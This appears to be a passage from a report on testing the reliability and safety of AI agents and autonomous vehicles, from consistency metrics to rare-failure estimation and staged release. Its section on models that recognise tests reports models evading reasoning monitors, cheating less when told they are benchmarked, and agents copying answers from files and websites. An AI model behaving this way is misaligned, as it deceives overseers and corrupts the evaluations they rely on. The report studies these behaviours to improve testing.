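The results are used to calculate twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last column gives the range of scores across the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard.

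| Dimension | Measure | What it compares | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across runs of the same task | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Types of action | The mix of actions across runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of actions across runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls across runs | 0.68–0.81 |
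| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults, divided by normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats, divided by normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy with new wordings, divided by normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures (0.5 is guessing) | 0.54–0.75 |
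| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence and outcome, task by task | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Tasks without a broken rule and all tasks | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | Severity of the worst violation, in tasks that had one | 0.39–0.88 |

Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more than injecting faults did. The median agent kept all of its accuracy when tools failed and 96% when formats changed, but only 87% when the wording changed. Most recent models stayed accurate under new wordings on τ-bench, while several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request leads to one of a few possible actions however the customer phrases it, whereas misreading a research question can send the agent on a different search.

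The fault test was milder than it appears. Its software triggers a fault in 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. About 10% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) outlast the retries, so the agent sees a failure in about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes ten calls has a 19% chance of seeing at least one failure. Also, 90% of the faults are obvious errors such as time-outs. The other 10% are incomplete, malformed or empty responses, which an agent could mistake for real data, much as Ariane 5's main computer treated diagnostic data as flight data. Rabanser and colleagues note that their changes cover only part of what agents meet in use and leave out, for example, a move to a new version of a tool.

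The robustness measures can also hide new failures. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 80 out of 100 with the original wording and tasks 21 to 100 with the new wording. It gets a perfect robustness score because its accuracy is still 80%, even though it fails 20 tasks that it solved with the original wording. A tester can find these failures by comparing results task by task.

Outcome consistency scores depend on the number of runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because some tasks will give the same result four or five times by chance. Scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of runs. Princeton has also corrected the formula, which used to give zero to any task with mixed results. Rabanser and colleagues reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75% in their early account of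 the work, and those figures are not comparable with the corrected ones.

The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability scores rose much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. As of late November 2026, the dashboard included no newer models, so its results may not apply to the systems companies are now considering.

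### Whether reliability is separate from accuracy

Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score is closely correlated with raw accuracy, although they describe their metrics as independent of it.

| Score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.31 |

The overall score is the average of the other three. Predictability varies most between agents, so it has the largest influence on the ranking, and its formula builds in a link to accuracy. The study measures it with the Brier score,

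1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²,

where *c* is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always reports full confidence gets a score exactly equal to its accuracy. A more modest agent, which correctly reports its average success rate *a* on every task, scores 1 − *a*(1 − *a*). That is 0.75 at 50% accuracy, 0.84 at 80% and 0.99 at 99%, although the agent never has any idea which tasks it will fail.

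Outcome consistency also can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)², where *a* is accuracy. This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so moderately accurate agents can differ in consistency much more than nearly perfect ones. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but say that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks.

The finding that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy is harder to interpret, because a rise of 0.1 in a reliability score is not the same amount of progress as a rise of 10 percentage points in accuracy, and a robustness score of 0.95 has little room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues calculated that agents would reach perfect reliability in three years if progress were linear. They consider linear progress unrealistic because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

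The separate measures are more useful than the overall score. Two agents on the dashboard have accuracies of 50.3% and 52.8%, but the first keeps 96% of its accuracy when the wording changes and the second keeps 76%. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scores only 0.54 for discrimination, so its confidence barely indicates which answers a person should check. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum for each before testing begins. For an agent that works unattended, the minimum should be much stricter for compliance than for steady costs.

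### Models that recognise a test

Test results may not match performance in real use, because the test is itself an unfamiliar environment. A simulator's camera images differ from real ones, so a self-driving taxi may fail in simulation at a junction it would handle well on the road, or the reverse. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The format was often enough to reveal a test, for example when the instructions asked for a file called "solution.py".

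A model's ability to recognise tests does not prove that it behaves differently during them. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 explicitly considered that it might be under evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception and cheating. It did so in 0.018% of cases in real conversations.

OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra (discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model's reasoning does not mention testing, that is therefore weaker evidence that the model has not noticed the test.

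Anthropic looks for this awareness inside the model as well as in its words. In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools linked an internal sign of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed those choices or by how much. Without this, a reader can't tell whether the audit makes the model look better or worse than it is.

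Running the same task with and without a statement that it is a test is a direct way to measure how being told about the test changes a system's behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports this comparison for a task that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

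If the same effect occurred elsewhere, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could underestimate how often it cheats by a factor of about five. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one artificial task. The model may also have suspected it was being tested even without the extra sentence, so 34% may not be its rate in real use either.

An agent that recognises a test can also look up the answers. Princeton researchers found that agents in their GAIA tests could read a file containing the correct answer and could see the benchmark's name in other files' paths. In many cases, agents went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The researchers have since removed the answers and the name, and blocked common sites that host answers. Anyone who runs an agent benchmark should read a sample of successful runs, because a success rate counts copied answers as well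 as solved tasks.

### Replaying real use before release

One way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from records of real use. Williams and colleagues tested this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from the current model's recent use, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
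2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader, and use its results to predict how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur after release.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare.

The replayed conversations were much harder to distinguish from real use than ordinary tests were. On all three measures of test awareness, their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

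The researchers predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden content or deceiving the user about a tool. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they made the comparison retrospectively. Across the three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The correlation overstates the accuracy of the predictions, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. It would be better to compare the predictions with the assumption that each rate would stay the same.

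By that standard, the results for GPT-5.4 were mixed. Replay was closer than the no-change assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds, with no significant advantage overall. It did better when the rate changed more, which is when a forecast matters most. Replay was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine whose rate changed less.

Across the releases, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay also correctly predicted whether it would go up or down 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests use conversations chosen because they had caused trouble before, and they cover only forbidden content. On the changes that both methods could predict, the usual tests were right 54% of the time, near chance, while replay was right 92% of the time.

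The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A company with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have approved the release based on the prediction, and the actual rate would have been more than three times its limit.

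To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the test system. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from the model's real behaviour had to come from the test system. The test system caused most of the largest errors. Without those errors, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect that their software generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since changed it.

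Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on the outside world. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another language model simulated the tools' responses. GPT-5.4 then tried to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. It mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulating model had no extra help, and in 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when that model could consult the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A stronger judge might still tell them apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts based on replayed coding sessions of this kind.

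Outsiders don't have a developer's private records, but they can use public data. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average prediction was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor could use WildChat to spot large differences but not to check a strict limit.

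A company that deploys someone else's model can run simpler tests before release. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents on simulated customers. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the software that interprets such calls. Tools that would change a customer's account return made-up responses in the right format, so the simulation can show that an agent asked for the right refund but not that the real payment system would process it. Nubank uses the simulation to screen out bad versions of an agent and relies on live results to decide what to deploy.

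Replay has limits that more realistic tools would not remove. The old conversations contain only what people asked the old model to do, and users may give a more capable model different work. The method of Williams and colleagues regenerates only one reply, so it can miss errors that build up over a long conversation. Because the same grader produces the prediction and checks it, the prediction and the check can match even when the rate is wrong. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million.

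## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

A random sample will probably contain no rare failures, so a tester has to look for them deliberately. Finding a failure and estimating how often it will occur in use are separate tasks. For example, Cruise knew what had gone wrong in its October 2023 accident well before it could estimate how often such a collision would occur.

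A search for failures doesn't measure how often they occur in normal use, because it deliberately makes them more common. Suppose a program steers 10,000 simulated drives towards danger and 500 of them end in a collision. That 5% rate depends on how good the program is at causing collisions, and the same car might collide once in a thousand miles of real driving or once in a billion. Developers can still replay the 500 collisions, fix their causes and add them to later tests.

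### Adaptive stress testing

If a search program can choose any events, it can nearly always make a vehicle fail. For example, it can make an oncoming car swerve across the road too late for any software to prevent a crash. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore look for the most likely way to reach a failure.

1. Define the failure, and build a simulator that gives a probability to every chance event, such as a sensor error or a slow response by a pilot.
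2. Let a search program choose these events at each moment of the simulation, in place of ordinary random numbers.
3. Score each run by adding up the logarithms of the chosen events' probabilities, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.
4. Use reinforcement learning to try more variations of the runs with the best scores, while still trying some unexplored choices.
5. Examine the most probable failures, and look for a common cause.

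Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A collision that needs one event with a 1 in 1,000 chance scores −3 in base-10 logarithms, while one that needs five events, each with a 1 in 10 chance, scores −5. The search ranks the first higher because it is 100 times as likely.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a failure in this problem as two aircraft passing within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator modeled sensors, aircraft and pilots, and was too complicated for the search to control each part directly, so the search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators instead. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search could return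 to a promising one and change what happened next.

The team tested encounters involving two and three aircraft and reported its results to the system's developers. It also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the older system that ACAS X was due to replace, and searched for encounters in which only ACAS X failed. The same comparison is useful whenever a developer updates a system, because a new version can have a lower overall failure rate and still fail in situations that the old one handled.

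The probability of a failure is the total probability of all the paths that lead to it, which can be far higher than that of the most likely path. If the most likely path has a chance of one in a billion, and 5,000 other paths have a chance of one in 10 billion each, the total is about one in 2 million, some 500 times as high. A search that finds no failure also doesn't prove that none exists.

### Adversarial scenario search for cars

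Most searches for failures of driverless cars work more simply. The tester provides a set of traffic scenarios, and a program simulates them and scores each run by how close it came to a collision. The program then keeps the most dangerous scenarios, changes or combines their speeds, positions and timing, and repeats the process. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), a review carried out with 21 practitioners at a car company, 16 of the 17 selected studies proposed ways to generate dangerous scenarios.

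The practitioners found most of these methods promising but often doubted that the scenarios were realistic. In some, a crash is unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 11 metres to stop, even with no reaction time, so it can't stop for a pedestrian who steps out 8 metres ahead. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that most such test methods ignore these limits and so reject cars unfairly. One of the reviewed methods avoids this by calculating the hardest situation a car could still handle, and the practitioners rated it highly.

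Passing the hardest tests doesn't show that a car will pass easier ones. An autopilot may brake for a car that cuts in very close but try to overtake one that leaves more room. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested whether eight openly available autopilots that handled a hard case also handled easier ones, and whether a car that could complete a manoeuvre could also complete it when started from any point along the way. Most lacked these properties. Testers therefore need to include easy and moderate cases as well as extreme ones.

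### Importance sampling

Importance sampling turns a deliberately biased test into an estimate of the failure rate. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in use, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails in it and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is then

μ = Σ *p*(*x*)*h*(*x*).

The tester draws situations from a different distribution *q*, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) changes nothing:

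μ = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*).

The failure rate is therefore the average of *h*(*x*) over runs drawn from *q*, with each run weighted by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). This weight is the density ratio again, and it cancels the bias the tester introduced.

Suppose one traffic signal in 1,000 is dark and a taxi drives through 1% of dark signals without stopping. This failure occurs at one signal in 100,000, so a plain test of 10,000 signals has a 90% chance of missing it. If the tester makes half of the simulated signals dark, 10,000 runs will produce about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, which is one in 100,000. Its standard error is about 14%. Plain sampling would need 5 million runs to be as precise.

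### When the proposal misses a way of failing

Suppose that low sun also dazzles the taxi's camera, making the taxi run a working signal at one crossing in 20,000. The true failure rate is then six in 100,000. If the tester's simulations don't include low sun, the estimate will still be about one in 100,000, with the same small standard error.

A proposal that includes low sun but makes it too rare can be almost as misleading. If this failure is 100 times rarer in the simulations than in use, each case has a weight of 100. About 99.5% of tests with 10,000 runs will contain no such case, and their estimates will be about a sixth of the true rate. Most of the other tests will contain one case, which alone adds 100/10,000 and brings the estimate above 1%. The estimates are correct on average, but hardly any of them are close to the true rate.

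Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. With *N* runs, the squared relative standard error is

[(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*]/*N*,

where *r* is the share of runs from the proposal that fail. *D* measures how unevenly the proposal raises the chances of different ways of failing, and is zero if it multiplies them all by the same factor. With only dark signals, *r* is 0.005 and *D* is zero, which gives the 14%. With the rare low-sun cases, *D* is about 7,000 and the true standard error is nearly 12 times the failure rate itself. The tester can't discover this from the runs, because the cases that make *D* large are the ones missing from them.

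### Accelerated vehicle testing

Feng and colleagues brought importance sampling to prominence in vehicle testing with *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous encounters, concentrated the training on safety-critical moments, and reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

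A later study shows how easily a proposal can miss failures. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated a car with a noisy sensor that meets one other car at a junction. They first ran plain simulations to find the real mix of collisions. When the other car came from the south, 707 million simulations produced 1,028 collisions. The plain simulations for all four directions took three weeks on a dedicated computer cluster.

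The researchers then compared two programs that learn to generate sensor errors that cause collisions. The first used the cross-entropy method, a standard way to build a proposal, which here fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the errors. The second was a diffusion model, which can represent more complicated patterns. The researchers scored how well each program covered the real variety of collisions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

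| Direction of the other car | Collision rate in plain simulations | Coverage, cross-entropy method | Coverage, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 in a million | No collisions found | 0.80 |
| West | 22 in a million | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| East | 92 in a million | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| North | 757 in a million | 0.48 | 0.90 |

A tester relying only on the cross-entropy method would have found no collisions from the south and might have concluded that there were none. The diffusion model did better everywhere but still covered less than half of the variety of collisions from the west. In practice, a tester would not have 707 million plain runs for comparison and so could not directly see what a method had missed. Building several proposals with different methods helps, because a kind of failure that only one of them finds suggests that all of them may be incomplete.

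### Subset simulation

Subset simulation avoids jumping straight to the rare failure. It divides the way there into stages that are each fairly common and multiplies their probabilities. For a car, the stages might be ever smaller distances to the nearest pedestrian:

*P*(failure) = *P*(stage 1) × *P*(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × *P*(failure, given the last stage before it).

1. Run a random sample of situations, and score how close each run came to failure.
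2. Keep the closest 10%, and use the score at their boundary as the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to these runs, in a way that preserves the relative probabilities of situations, and reject any change that takes a run back across the threshold.
4. Score the new runs, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of them are failures.
5. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

Subset simulation can require far fewer runs than plain sampling. In plain sampling with *N* runs, the squared relative standard error for an event of probability *P* is (1 − *P*)/(*PN*), so estimating a one-in-a-million probability with a 10% error takes 100 million runs. Subset simulation can reach the same event in six stages, each with a conditional probability of one in ten. With *n* independent runs per stage, each stage adds 0.9/(0.1*n*), or 9/*n*, to the squared error, for a total of 54/*n*. Setting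 this equal to 0.01 gives 5,400 runs per stage, or about 32,000 in total.

More runs are needed in practice because the runs after the first stage are not independent. Each is a slightly changed version of another, so ten runs descended from the same survivor provide less information than ten fresh ones. If such runs have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for clustered trials raises the total to about 105,000. Errors can also carry over from one stage to the next. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses 20,000 runs per stage in its example of a one-in-100,000 event, whereas the formula for independent runs would give 4,500.

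The score can cause worse problems than correlation does. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest road user. A taxi that fails to notice a dark traffic signal at an empty junction gets a safe score, and the first stage may discard every such run. The same mistake at a busy junction could kill someone. Some failures also give no warning, so no intermediate stage leads to them. The practitioners in the review by Song and colleagues said they already used similar techniques, and named the very large number of variables in a traffic scenario as the main limitation.

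Wang, Dong and colleagues replace the hand-made score with one learned from examples of failures and successes. On software that reads handwritten digits, this reduced the average error by a factor of 400 to 500 compared with a tuned traditional version. They also estimated how often users get a language model to break its safety rules. Their estimates differed from the reference rates by an average of 2.6%, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. The result also depends on an assumed share of users who attack the model, which a company may not know before release.

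### Forecasting from the worst queries

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can answer the same query harmlessly 9,999 times and harmfully the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

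Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this variation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict what will happen with more queries than they test.

1. Draw a sample of queries from the expected use of the model.
2. Estimate each query's probability of producing the bad behaviour, either from many repeated answers or from the model's own word probabilities.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities, and fit a curve to them.
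4. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected after release.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. The curve is

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*),

where the ten highest values determine *c* and *k*. In an invented example, one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, for a tenfold increase in queries. The curve continues to shrink it by a third each time, to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although the worst of the 1,000 tested did so only once in 10,000 answers.

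Small differences in the sample greatly change the forecast. If the worst query in the test had a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the same calculation would give 0.03%, about a fiftieth of the first forecast.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the work, highlights that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, including samples of only 100 queries, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted all the queries instead of the worst ten. Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten can warn a developer that a problem is likely, but they can't show that a system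 meets a limit when the margin is small.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other answers with the same content. The tests also assumed that later queries resemble earlier ones, but attackers can change their approach once they see what fails.

### Estimating the rate for one query

Jones and colleagues need a probability for each query, and estimating it by plain repetition takes many answers. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. Broadly, they take answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas a plain test of that size would have a 95% chance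 of producing no failures.

Another model also reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each. Rewording often changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's rate rose from about one in a million to 19%. A rate estimated from a single wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to people who ask for the same thing in different words.

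Angell and colleagues report that rates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. This test was fairly easy because they split the wordings at random, so nearly every request in the larger group also had a version in the smaller one. The worst cases on new topics would be harder to predict.

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, is designed for much rarer events. It trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, and penalises the copy for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. The penalty is meant to stop the copy from learning only one easy way to produce the event. Training can begin before anyone has seen the event because it uses a score that rises as the event becomes more likely, whereas Angell and colleagues need examples of the bad behaviour to build their altered model.

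The researchers tested 319 events, the rarest with probabilities of about one in a billion, on two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in GPT-2's longest outputs, about 1,100 runs were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million runs. Training each copy took another 38,400 runs, but the total computation was still about 950 times less than for plain sampling.

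Most of these events were the appearance of particular words, and the rest depended on a simple profanity score. Yang and colleagues chose the word events because their true rates can be calculated from the model's word probabilities, which is impossible for an event such as "the agent deletes important data". The advantage over plain sampling shrank when an event required three words. The method was 11 times as efficient as plain sampling for the rarest set of three words in any order, but less efficient for more common sets.

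Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), try a third approach. They blend a model with a less safe version of itself in different proportions, measure the failure rate where it is high, and extend the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, the method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling to separate requests that the model sometimes obeys from those it never obeyed in 100,000 attempts. Sorting requests this way is easier than estimating how often the model obeys each one, and they acknowledge that the trend may not hold elsewhere.

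| Work | Quantity estimated | Rarest events with a reliable check | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Highest rate among many future queries | Not limited to one rate; up to 90,000 queries | Future queries resemble tested ones |
| Angell and colleagues | Rate for one query | About 1 in 10,000 | Examples of the failure and access to the model's internals |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Rate for one query | About 1 in 100,000 | A less safe version and a steady trend |
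| Yang and colleagues | Rate for one query | About 1 in a billion | A useful score and the ability to retrain the model |

No one has yet shown that these methods work for runs as long as those of current agents. A run's weight is the product of one factor for each word or part of a word. If the altered and original models differ by about 10% at each one, in varying directions, the weights will typically vary by a factor of about 2 after 50 words, the longest output Yang and colleagues tested. After 10,000 words they will vary by a factor of about 22,000, and the estimate will depend almost entirely on a handful of runs.

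Importance sampling also requires finding at least some failures. ARC, an AI alignment research organisation, gives the example of a model that turns its input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code may be impossible in practice, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating all codes as equally likely. ARC tested methods that estimate a probability from a model's internal activity without finding any failures. On very small models, these methods were better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

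### A wrong model of the inputs

All these estimates depend on how often each situation occurs in use. If a power cut darkens a third of the signals, failures at dark signals alone raise the taxi's overall failure rate from one in 100,000 to about one in 300, no matter how many simulations the tester ran.

The probability of a rare combination of failures is particularly hard to estimate. Lee and colleagues treat disturbances at different moments as independent once the state of the simulation is known. If a camera misses a pedestrian in one frame out of 100, this assumption gives ten misses in a row a probability of one in 10²⁰. But if mud on the lens causes the misses, one miss makes the next almost certain, and the true probability could be close to one in 100. Developers should look for such shared causes in real recordings before trusting a very small estimate.

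### The gap between simulation and reality

A simulator also has its own errors. If it wrongly turns one safe drive in 100,000 into a collision, an estimate of one collision in a million drives is meaningless. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues found that in a few of their simulated collisions, cars moved sideways abnormally after impact. The practitioners in Song and colleagues' review rated the question of how to validate simulators 4.2 out of 5 for importance and urgency, close to the highest rating of 4.4.

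More common events can partly check the simulated estimate. A one-in-a-million collision is too rare to measure on the road, but a situation close enough to failure to reach the third stage of a subset simulation has a probability of one in 1,000. If a fleet records 300,000 comparable situations, about 300 should be this close to failure, give or take 6%. A very different number would show that the simulator, the score or the assumed mix of situations is wrong. A similar number would support the early stages, though the simulator could still be wrong about what happens nearer the collision.

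Developers of aircraft collision avoidance systems test them in flight as well as in simulation. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), they first fly a small number of scripted encounters in controlled airspace, always at a safe distance, and then test the system in real operations. For ACAS Xa, one version of ACAS X, this operational testing took nine months of flying across the United States. Such flights can't measure a very low collision rate, but they can expose wrong assumptions about sensors, pilots and traffic.

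For language models, the simulator is often the model itself, which removes one source of error, but an automated grader usually decides what counts as a failure. If the true failure rate is one in a million, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 will produce about 100 false alarms for every real failure. People should read the answers behind an estimate, starting with those that have the largest weights.

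### Failures that nobody defined

A search for collisions will miss other kinds of failure. Many simulations stop at the first impact, so they could not have found the flaw in Cruise's software, which caused harm after the impact. A simulation with only one driverless taxi also could not have revealed the backlog of requests in the San Francisco power cut.

Developers may also know about a kind of failure and give it low priority. One method Song and colleagues reviewed looks for deadlocks, in which several driverless vehicles wait for one another indefinitely. The practitioners considered deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority, although they expected them to matter more in large fleets. The incidents San Francisco's fire department recorded show that stopped taxis can do harm too.

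A tester can widen the search by scoring other outcomes, such as how long a car blocks a lane or how many files an agent changes without being asked. The tester can also let some simulations continue after the first failure, and have people watch a random sample of the runs scored as safe.

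## Releasing in stages, detecting unfamiliar inputs and containing errors

A system can pass every test its developer can run and still fail unacceptably often. For example, after 3,000 trials without a failure, the document-editing agent could still be failing one task in 1,000. The developer can plan the release so that even this failure rate would do little harm and would soon be noticed.

### The stages

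1. The system receives real inputs and proposes actions but has no authority to carry them out. A person or an older system does the work, and the developer compares the proposals with what they did.
2. The system acts, but a person approves each action, or at least each one that nobody could undo.
3. The system acts alone in restricted conditions, such as a few streets in daylight or payments below $100.
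4. The developer adds exposure or relaxes one restriction at a time, so that the cause of any new failures is easier to find.

The first stage can do almost no harm, but it provides little evidence about how errors compound. Because nobody carries out the agent's edits, each step starts from a person's work, and the agent's earlier errors never affect its later steps. Jin and colleagues found that agents fixed far more bugs when they started from correct code than from their own edits, and the first stage measures something like their performance from correct code.

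### How large a stage should be

Let *u* be the upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful failures, and *h* the number of such failures the developer could accept in the next stage. The largest stage is then

*n* = *h*/*u*.

After *N* trials without a failure, *u* is about 3/*N*, so *n* is *hN*/3. With 3,000 clean tests and an *h* of 1, the first stage can have 1,000 tasks. If none of those fails, *u* falls to 3/4,000 and the next stage can have about 1,333. Each clean stage increases the total by a third, so reaching 3 million tasks takes 24 stages. A developer who could accept three failures per stage, an *h* of 3, could double the total each time and reach 3 million in ten.

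The calculation may count test trials only if the tests resembled real use. Otherwise *N* should start from the first stage of real operation.

Salako and Muhammad describe a more formal version by Bishop and colleagues, called confidence bootstrapping. It uses conservative Bayesian inference to set a lower limit on the chance that the next stretch of operation will have no failures. The developer bases each stage on that limit, which rises as the system operates safely for longer.

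*h* must be much smaller for severe failures. If the developer will accept only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deleted database during a stage, 3,000 tests without a deletion justify a stage of only one task. No practical schedule can start with a single task, so the developer has to make the deletion impossible or reversible before release.

### When to stop

A stopping rule sets how many failures will end a stage, and the developer should choose it before the stage begins. Suppose the tolerable failure rate is one in 10,000 tasks and a stage has 5,000 tasks.

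| Stop at | Chance of stopping a system that fails once in 10,000 tasks | Chance of stopping one that fails once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 39% | 99% |
| Second failure | 9% | 96% |
| Third failure | 1.4% | 88% |

Stopping at the second failure is a reasonable compromise when failures are easy to fix, but the rule for severe failures should be to stop at the first.

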